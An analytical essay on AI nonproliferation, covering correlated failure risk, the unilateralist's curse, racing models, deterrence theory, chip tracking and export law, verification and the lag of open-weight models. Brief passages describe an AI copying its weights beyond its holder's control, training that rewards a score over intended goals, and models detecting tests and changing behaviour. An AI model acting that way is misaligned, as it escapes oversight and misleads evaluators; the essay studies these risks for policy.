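Suppose fifty holders run identical systems with one hidden flaw, and there is a 1% chance each year that something triggers it everywhere. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 1%, however many holders there are. If each system instead had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail would be 39%. Both cases average one system failure every two years, but the shared flaw makes all fifty fail at once, and a society that could cope with one failing system might not cope with fifty.

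Real cases probably lie between fully shared and fully independent risks. If half of each holder's 1% annual risk of failure came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, fifty holders would have about a 23% chance of at least one failure in a year, and in some of those years all fifty would fail together.

Allowing only two models in the world, each running as millions of copies, would reduce the number of independent ways for things to go wrong, but it would also make whole economies depend on the same two sets of weights. A society with twenty different models would see more failures but might have nineteen working systems left after each one. Whether that is better depends again on the premise about severity, because society would have to be able to survive a single failure.

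### The unilateralist's curse

The risk can come from honest disagreement as well as from malice or error in running a system. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which everyone wants only the common good and any member can take some action alone. Each member estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If the action is in fact harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value enough to act.

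One example from people who want few such systems is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him but had not. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same risk formula applies, but *p* is now the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one. In the standard example, errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the action's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. A single person then makes this mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty.

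If twenty companies hold comparable AI models and nineteen decide that publishing the weights is too dangerous, the twentieth can still publish, and nobody can undo the release. This could happen even if no company is greedy or careless, although commercial pressure would make it more likely.

The curse is strongest for close calls. If the action were harmful by three standard deviations instead of one, the chance that any of twenty people would take it would fall below 3%. But the standard deviation here measures how wrong people's estimates tend to be, and experts disagree widely about how much harm an advanced model could do, so even a very harmful release might be a close call. The calculation also assumes that people err independently. Companies that read the same research and hire from the same universities probably share many of their errors, which makes a lone dissenter less likely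 and a mistake by the whole group more likely.

Reducing the number of holders is only one remedy. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should try to become less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence and reasoning, demand a higher estimated benefit before acting, or hold a vote and obey it. In the example with five people, a majority vote cuts the chance of a harmful decision from 58% to about 3%, without removing anyone from the group. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

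One good reason to want few holders of such systems is that a small group has some chance of deciding together. A vote works only if everyone who can act knows about it and respects the result. Twenty known companies might manage that, but 10,000 anonymous people with downloaded copies could not.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that following the principle throughout history would have done net good, because much progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to argue against the paper. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissidents'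 successes better than their failures, and that excessive deference to authority may have held people back in the past, so that the curse was a useful counterweight. Neither reply settles the historical question. For AI, it may matter more that Ellsberg's critics could respond to the leak with arguments, which would not stop an epidemic.

### Why racing developers take more risks

The formulas above treat each holder's risk as fixed, but competition can raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI.

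Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with *e = 0* doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e = 1* considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

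Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows any capability, even its own, each one weighs two effects of cutting safety slightly. The cut makes it likelier to win, which is worth more the greater the enmity. It also makes the AI more dangerous if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability *1/n* for *n* teams. The two effects balance at

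*s = μ / (e × n)*

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams means less safety, because each one is less likely to win and so has less to lose by gambling. The table gives the risk of disaster that their formulas produce with maximum enmity and *μ = 2*, where differences in skill count for somewhat more than cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
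| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can make the race safer if skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ = 5*, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. This is because only weak teams skimp on safety in that situation, and the winner of a larger field is seldom weak.

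Information about capabilities also raises the risk in most of these cases, which complicates arms control. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind, consistent with Stafford and colleagues' finding about closely matched rivals. Schmidt wants the United States and China to notify each other of new training runs. In this model, such notices could make both sides more reckless by showing how close the race is. However, the model doesn't include inspectors who check precautions, and a notice that came with evidence about safety might have the opposite effect. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

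The model concerns developers, so limiting who may hold finished systems would not by itself slow the race. It also assumes that the first AI decides the whole outcome, which may be false if several companies reach similar capabilities within months of each other. Its most useful result for policy may be that reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk however many teams there are, as two bitter rivals can be more dangerous than five teams that would accept each other's success.

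### Would more holders deter one another?

Waltz denied that more nuclear states meant more danger. He wrote in 1981 that most people assume each new nuclear state adds to the chance of nuclear war, which is the reasoning behind the risk formula. He thought this ignored how the weapons change their owners' behaviour. In his view, nuclear war is so destructive that even a small chance of retaliation stops a government from starting one, so *p* in the formula falls when a state's enemies also have the bomb.

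Waltz's argument depended on leaders being sensitive to what they could lose, even if they were neither wise nor good. Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he quickly stopped goading Britain when it seemed that British troops might come. Rulers "want to have a country that they can continue to rule". An anonymous attack would not tempt them either, because they could not be sure of staying unidentified. Waltz set three conditions for a deterrent force: part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back, it must not have to fire early in response to what may be a false alarm, and it must be protected against accidental or unauthorized use. He expected new nuclear states to meet these conditions and thought it fortunate that the weapons were spreading slowly.

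The American political scientist Scott Sagan, in *More Will Be Worse*, answered that nuclear weapons are controlled in practice by military organisations, which have their own routines, biases and interests. Officers tend to favour attacking before an enemy grows stronger, because they are trained to seek military victory and leave the political consequences to others. Large organisations also suffer from goal displacement, in which people focus on a narrow measure of success and lose sight of its purpose. Sagan tested his argument on the United States because its military was highly professional and under strong civilian control, so any problems found there were likely to be worse elsewhere. He compared the superpowers' record to a walk across thin ice, since two states managing it once didn't show that others could do so safely.

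*Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz completely unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time, which restates the risk formula in words. This is a little unfair to Waltz, who accepted that small states might someday use nuclear weapons and argued that this would not end the world. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, adds that theories of rational deterrence leave out important parts of the problem, and worries about a world with several regional nuclear rivalries instead of the Cold War's single large one.

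For AI, the question is which of these premises still hold when the holders are not states.

A company has an address, managers and money to lose, so it is sensitive to costs, but only up to the point of bankruptcy. A company that causes harm worth a hundred times its assets loses no more than one that causes harm worth twice its assets. The threat of bankruptcy is therefore a much weaker restraint than the threat of destruction is for a country's ruler. Sagan's premise applies easily to companies, since they also have routines, rival departments, and staff whose bonuses may depend on a launch date.

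Waltz's argument about deterrence mostly fails for individuals. A person with a downloaded model may be hard to identify and has no cities that a victim could threaten in return, and some terrorists are willing to die. Sagan's argument about organisations doesn't apply to someone acting alone, but such a person also has no colleagues who might refuse to help.

An AI system that copied its weights to computers outside its holder's control would in effect control itself. Deterring it would require knowing what outcomes it acts to avoid, which is difficult because its weights are so hard to interpret. The threat of shutting down one copy may do little to deter it if others are running. Goal displacement has a close counterpart in AI training, which rewards a measurable score that may differ from what the developers wanted.

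Deterrence remains most plausible between governments, but AI changes it even there. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project, for instance by cyberattack or by bombing its data centres. This reverses Waltz's first condition, because he thought nuclear peace was stable when enough weapons would survive an attack, while this scheme depends on projects being easy to sabotage. A government that thinks its project is vulnerable has reason to hide it or hurry, and one that sees a rival pulling ahead has reason to launch the kind of preventive attack that worried Sagan.

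Waltz's argument also depended on nuclear weapons spreading slowly. They did, from seven states by his count in 1981 to nine today, so governments had decades to adapt to each newcomer. Publishing an AI model's weights can give thousands of people a copy within a day.

### Fewer holders, more powerful holders

The main objection to scarcity is that it concentrates power. The risk formula counts every catastrophe equally, but the damage one bad holder can do depends on who can resist. If fifty states have comparable systems, an aggressor faces forty-nine that can defend themselves, whereas nobody can stop a state that has the only one.

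Hendrycks and colleagues favour restriction, but they also take seriously the danger of a single state controlling superintelligence. They suggest that such a state might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs, and that AI surveillance could sustain a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. Their strategy would keep AI weapons from terrorists while letting the major powers check one another. They argue for a few holders rather than one, but give no exact number.

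The danger also exists inside a country. People who want to seize power by force have usually needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and a coup can collapse when enough of them refuse. A leader or chief executive whose AI agents could do that work would need far fewer accomplices. If fewer people controlled such systems, fewer could attempt this, but anyone who did would also face fewer rivals able to stop them.

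One reply is that many people can share control even when there are few holders. A state could divide control of one system among several bodies, so that no person could give it a dangerous order alone, and courts or a legislature could oversee them. Nuclear states have some experience of this. Sagan advised keeping arsenals small, storing weapon components apart from the missiles or aircraft that would carry them, and leaving civilian organisations in charge of the warheads. But the holder must be willing to adopt and maintain such arrangements, and a government planning to abuse the system has a strong reason to dismantle them. Any authority that watches the holders could also abuse its powers.

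Bostrom and colleagues also raise a problem of fairness with their own voting rule. If only those who can act have a vote, three holders of a technology might decide something that affects millions of people who oppose it. The vote may also favour action, because people who thought the technology was a bad idea never built it and so can't vote. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. Anyone proposing to limit AI to a few states or companies has to answer that question, because the limit deliberately excludes more people.

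### Would many defenders outweigh a few attackers?

Another objection is that each additional holder may not add risk. Most people who get a powerful system will not attack anyone, and many will use it to find weaknesses, detect intrusions or develop medicines. If these uses make attacks less likely to succeed, wider spread could lower the total risk. For example, governments once had a near-monopoly on strong encryption, and its spread now protects ordinary people's bank accounts and messages, though it also helps criminals.

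The formula gives a rough estimate of what share of catastrophes the defenders would have to stop. Three holders with a yearly risk of 1% each have a combined risk of about 3%. For fifty holders to have the same combined risk, each one's risk would have to fall to about 0.06%, so the extra defenders would need to stop about 94% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. With 10,000 holders, they would need to stop about 99.97%.

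Those figures are more plausible in computer security than they look, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it, and a defender can search a program for weaknesses before releasing it. But many organisations install repairs late, and old equipment may never get them. Defence is harder in biology, because a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, while a contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker. The balance between attack and defence is therefore likely to differ between dangers, and a single limit for all powerful AI would be too strict for some and too loose for others. Society can also build up defences to withstand misuse, an approach often called resilience, either instead of keeping a system scarce or alongside it.

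Defenders also may not need their own copy of a model's weights. Anthropic's trusted early users of Claude Mythos 5, for example, could use it to patch their software without being able to copy it. That weakens the argument that good defence requires many organisations to hold the weights, but it leaves defenders dependent on whom the company chooses to trust. A hospital in a country on bad terms with the company's government might get no access and would still face any attacker who had stolen a copy.

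## What could be counted: AI chips and model weights

To account for AI as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, inspectors would need something to count. Developers train a model using chips, data, algorithms (here, training methods) and expert staff, and the result is a file of weights. Fissile material suits accounting because inspectors can see and weigh it, whoever has it keeps it from everyone else, and a bomb or reactor uses it up. Most of what goes into AI lacks at least two of these properties.

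| | Can inspectors see it? | Can they count it? | Can a holder keep others from using it? | Does use exhaust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, partly by its radiation | Yes, by weight | Yes | Yes |
| AI chips | In large clusters, yes | Yes, by serial number | Yes | No, though chips age |
| Model weights | No | No, since copies are identical and nearly free | Only while the file stays secret | No |
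| Training data | Partly, as much of it is public text | Not usefully | Only private collections | No |
| Algorithms | No | No | Only while they stay secret | No |
| Expertise | The people, but not what they know | Only as a headcount | Partly, since staff change jobs | No, it grows with use |

Of AI chips and model weights, only chips come close to being as easy to track as uranium and plutonium, and even they are harder to find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. Chips emit no radiation, as Sastry and colleagues noted.

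A bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium, so inspectors who count the plutonium can work out the largest number of bombs it could make. Chips can be reused to train one model after another, so from a count of chips inspectors can work out only how fast the owner could train models. In this respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. The weights are like the enriched uranium, except that inspectors can't count them.

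In the nonproliferation chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose three lines of defence. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from terrorists and small pariah states. Information security protects weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. AI security guards against misuse of the models companies offer to the public. They put chips first and aim to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

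Their reason is that compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the yield of a bomb. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that a developer without chips will fall behind. It is less relevant to terrorists, who would probably steal or download a frontier model rather than train one.

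### Tracking a chip from the factory to the data centre

Control is easiest at the factory, because few companies can make chips that run the most capable models. The American company Nvidia designs many of these chips, and Taiwan is central to their production. Chip factories also depend on tools from firms such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. If a few firms and countries cooperated, a government could learn roughly how many chips are made.

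*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes export licences for AI chips. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any transfers the buyer intends to make. Companies with a good record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move.

Together, the licences and reports would form a register of who has which chips and where. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a single global register, with a chain of custody for each chip. Malaysia is starting on a smaller scale. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

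A register shows only where chips should be, but officials can check where a chip actually is by timing its reply to a trusted server, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. No signal travels faster than about 300 km per millisecond, and this one must travel both ways, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be at most 750 km away. If a landmark in Singapore received such a reply, officials could be sure that the chip was not in mainland China, which is well over 1,500 km away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

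Hendrycks and colleagues expect such checks to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The checks fail if someone extracts the key, because a decoy in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in China. They also can't determine what the chip is computing or for whom.

Inspectors would therefore still have to visit facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and then illegally reroutes them to China. Inspectors would find fewer chips there than the owner had declared. Tamper-evident cameras could watch the remaining chips between visits. Inspectors would also check that the owner had disposed of any chips reported as broken or obsolete, since an owner could otherwise write off working chips and resell them. Penalties could include fines, criminal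 charges and a ban on future shipments.

Manufacturers can also build limits into a chip, which nobody can do with uranium. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new cryptographic licence, or it could block connections to chips that are not on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues think that updates to firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could add such features without a physical redesign. They expect these features to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, but not to provide perfect security. Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further by capping the number of operations a chip can perform, but they concede that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

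### US law at the end of 2026

The United States already licenses exports of advanced chips, but Chinese companies got around the rules by renting computing power abroad. An American rule of October 2023 restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover computing power sold as a service. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought chips and rented time on them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

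The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for an American-owned company that meets reporting requirements. The rule uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, including the software that recommends products in online shops, which is exempt.

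"Large amounts" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch's figures in The Vanguard USA. Linked sites count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work among them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the exporter must also obtain information about the data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't provide it, the government presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

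The rule may be open to legal challenge. The Bureau had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover selling computing power as a service, and it had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau appears to be claiming wider powers under the existing statute with the new rule.

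The same rule removed an export control on model weights, the file that the chips produce, while the United States was extending its export controls on chips. The removed control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced.

Congress may add to the controls on chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 lawmakers cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. None of the bills was law yet. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict the tools that ASML, Tokyo Electron and others can sell to Chinese chipmakers. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or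 inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Weeks later Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for government audits. It is now hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible, though Nvidia has not yet shown that its software works against an owner who is trying to deceive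 it.

The bill's wording may matter more than the technology. The version a House committee passed in March let the Commerce Department choose between on-site audits and location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, so an owner who knew the date could move chips around beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the quoted text supports this reading, and the IAEA makes some of its visits unannounced for the same reason. The objection is strongest for a few hundred chips, since tens of thousands would be very hard to move before a visit.

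American law also has a different target from *Superintelligence Strategy*. The new rule and the bills are mainly meant to hold back China, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, and hope China will guard its own chips for the same reason. They compare this with the American programme that helped secure Russia's uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. It may be difficult to ask for China's help against terrorists and rogue states while denying it chips.

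### What an inspector could see of a large training run

Suppose an agreement requires countries to declare any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Suppose also that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of an H100. The run then needs

*10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds*

Finishing in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, requires about 29,000 chips. Half as many chips would take 200 days, and 750, the threshold in the new American rule, would take more than ten years. That makes the rule strict for anyone who wants to train a model on this scale.

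From outside, an inspector could see a large building with heavy cooling equipment and a substantial power supply. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. This seems optimistic for a site of this size, since a satellite image may not show whether the servers inside hold AI chips.

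Inside, the inspector could count the chips, check their serial numbers against the register and read the electricity meter. The inspector could then calculate the most computation the chips could have done. Even at full rated speed, 29,000 chips could perform only about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days, so the operator could not have used more than that to train a model there in that time.

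The inspector could not tell from the chips alone what they had been doing. An operator could claim that they had spent the hundred days answering customers' questions, and the electricity bill might look much the same. To check the claim, the inspector would need logs of the work and some assurance that they were genuine. The accounts might then resemble the IAEA's sum for nuclear material:

*operations unaccounted for = what the chips could have done − what the logs show*

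Even if this sum were accurate to within 5%, an operator with 580,000 chips could hide the entire 10²⁶ run in the margin of error. Nuclear plants that handle large amounts of material have the same problem, but the IAEA can at least take samples of what they produce.

A register with a badly chosen threshold could also miss the run. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures from proposals for regulation, 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations for a training run. The run in the example uses ten times the second figure, but its cluster is rated at only about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a register of clusters above 10²⁰ would leave it out.

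### Guarding the weights

Once training ends, the file containing the model's weights is the most dangerous item in the building. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone could copy it over a 10-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. Running it takes about thirty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a thousandth of the number that trained it. Inspectors looking for clusters of 29,000 chips would have no reason to notice such a small group.

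Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely on securing weights instead of counting them. Companies would give access only to staff who need it, protect the file with several defences, and watch for insiders who might leak it. Governments would help vet employees and share what they know about foreign hackers. A company could also announce that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, so a thief could not be sure the stolen model was safe to use. The announcement might deter theft even if it were a bluff.

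They want this security to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological leakers, but think stopping the most capable states is implausible. They write that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would send that talent abroad. Closing every route for espionage could also take years. Their judgment is reasonable, but it means any state with good enough spies could obtain the weights.

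They think that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then get the weights too. They propose an international ban on publishing models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. They draw on the Biological Weapons Convention, which may fit better than the NPT, since Sastry and colleagues found no direct nuclear parallel for the release of weights.

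The third line of defence protects models that remain on a company's own computers. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model produces, and build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal activity shows work related to weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems with such protections resisted tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded. But these protections do little once someone has stolen the weights.

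For these safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stress-test models, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They do not want a licensing system like the one for nuclear plants, because good practice in AI can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest instead that the law should presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their system to cause great harm. This would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards, although no company could pay for the damage from an epidemic.

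### Could rivals check on each other?

A country can impose most of these controls by itself, but a limit that binds rival states also requires each to check on the others. Baker studied what nuclear arms control suggests about such checks, reviewing three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system that states widely used has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violation. Weaker early systems did fail, as the IAEA's did in Iraq.

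This record is encouraging, but it covers only known violations, and there were few attempts to detect any violations.

Baker considers only the training of models on industrial numbers of specialised chips with built-in verification mechanisms. For this case, Baker concludes that states could reduce the main difficulties to a level they have managed before, if they prepare. One difficulty is secrecy, since companies and governments will fear that inspectors are spies. But nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Another difficulty is cost, but rough calculations suggest that inspecting chips would cost at most slightly more than nuclear inspections. A third is the lack of legal precedents, which states overcame in the nuclear case by starting small. They inspected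 research reactors before whole nuclear industries, and medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

To prepare, engineers must develop affordable and secure ways to check what chips have done without exposing private data, and governments must set up an initial verification system, however incomplete, with legal powers they could quickly extend if the political will appeared. Neither was in place at the end of 2026. Nvidia's software locates chips but does not verify what they computed, and the American rules control only American exports and give no one the right to inspect American data centres. Both could still be useful practice because they produce records and trained officials. Baker also warns that states may tolerate less expense and intrusion in checks on AI than in checks on nuclear weapons as long as AI security remains a fairly low priority.

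Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is less hopeful about the politics, and starts from the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from seismology. The two sides did not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

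Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. National laws would require companies to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and request access to a site when something looked wrong. The two governments would have to decide questions that engineers could not settle for them, such as how large a gap in the accounts to tolerate.

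He mainly warns that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Logs precise enough to show that a run stayed just under the limit might also reveal how efficiently a laboratory uses its chips, which is a trade secret and perhaps a military one. If the parties make the logs less precise to protect that secret, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand even more intrusive checks. Better analytical tools catch more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same data, so they don't resolve this trade-off.

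Daley adds that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to warn its rival. This obstacle is more basic than any Baker lists, and better chips would not remove it.

Even perfect records of chips and operations would not show what a model can do. Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect. AI has no equivalent measure. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and recent models can often detect a test and change their behaviour.

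This is partly why Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on compute. Inspectors can at least measure compute, and they can apply the limit before training starts. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the number of operations is an indirect measure of danger, and that better training methods will make any fixed limit outdated. They suggest that a panel of experts revise the limit whenever a new model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier ones needed.

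## How long a limit could last

Better training methods make any fixed limit on compute outdated, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous AI capability scarce needs to know how long a limit would last. The capability can spread if someone steals or leaks the model's weights, if a developer publishes them, or if another developer independently trains a comparable model, which gets cheaper every year.

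A limit lasts only until someone steals the model, a company publishes an equally capable one, or another developer builds one independently. Perfect security at one company achieves little once a rival has published an equally capable model, and a ban on publishing doesn't prevent theft. Theft could happen on the day training ends. Companies decide when to publish, and a government could forbid them to. Independent development is harder to forbid, because the knowledge it needs keeps spreading.

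Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, in which they train a model on another model's answers. This copies some of the other model's ability without access to its weights. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, a company that keeps its weights secure can still have some of its model's ability copied through the answers it sells.

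### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobody knows how long a strict limit would last, because nobody has tried one. The nearest evidence is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. Epoch combines results from many tests into one score for each model. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To decide this, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and, leniently, counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the estimate rose to six months.

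The true lag may be longer. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. It also warns that companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests suggest.

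For misuse, the lag in specific dangerous skills matters more than the lag in general ability. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

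AISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The other kind of test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

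These results are less dramatic than the press coverage. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) said GLM-5.2 matched the agentic abilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it less capable than Opus 4.8 at hacking.

A month later Moonshot released Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still places it significantly below the newest frontier models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking.

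In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Open models lagging by four to seven months would have matched them between August and November, but AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

All these figures reflect present arrangements, under which Chinese companies are free to publish their best weights. If China also enforced a strict limit and those companies stopped publishing them, a terrorist group would have to steal a model or train its own, and the delay could be much longer than seven months.

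### What falling costs do to the chip count

Even if nobody published anything, training a model to a given level of ability would take fewer and fewer operations, because researchers find better training methods and better data. Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. Some are about threefold, others are about sixfold, and one ranges from 16-fold to 60-fold.

The training run described earlier needed about 29,000 chips for 100 days. The table shows, for each rate, how many chips of the same type would produce an equally capable model in the same time. The last column shows when that number would fall below 750, roughly the threshold for the new American rule on data centres.

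| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Below 750 chips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9,700 | 3,200 | 1,070 | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | 4,800 | 810 | 134 | 2 years |
| 16 times | 1,800 | 113 | 7 | 16 months |
| 60 times | 480 | 8 | Less than 1 | 11 months |

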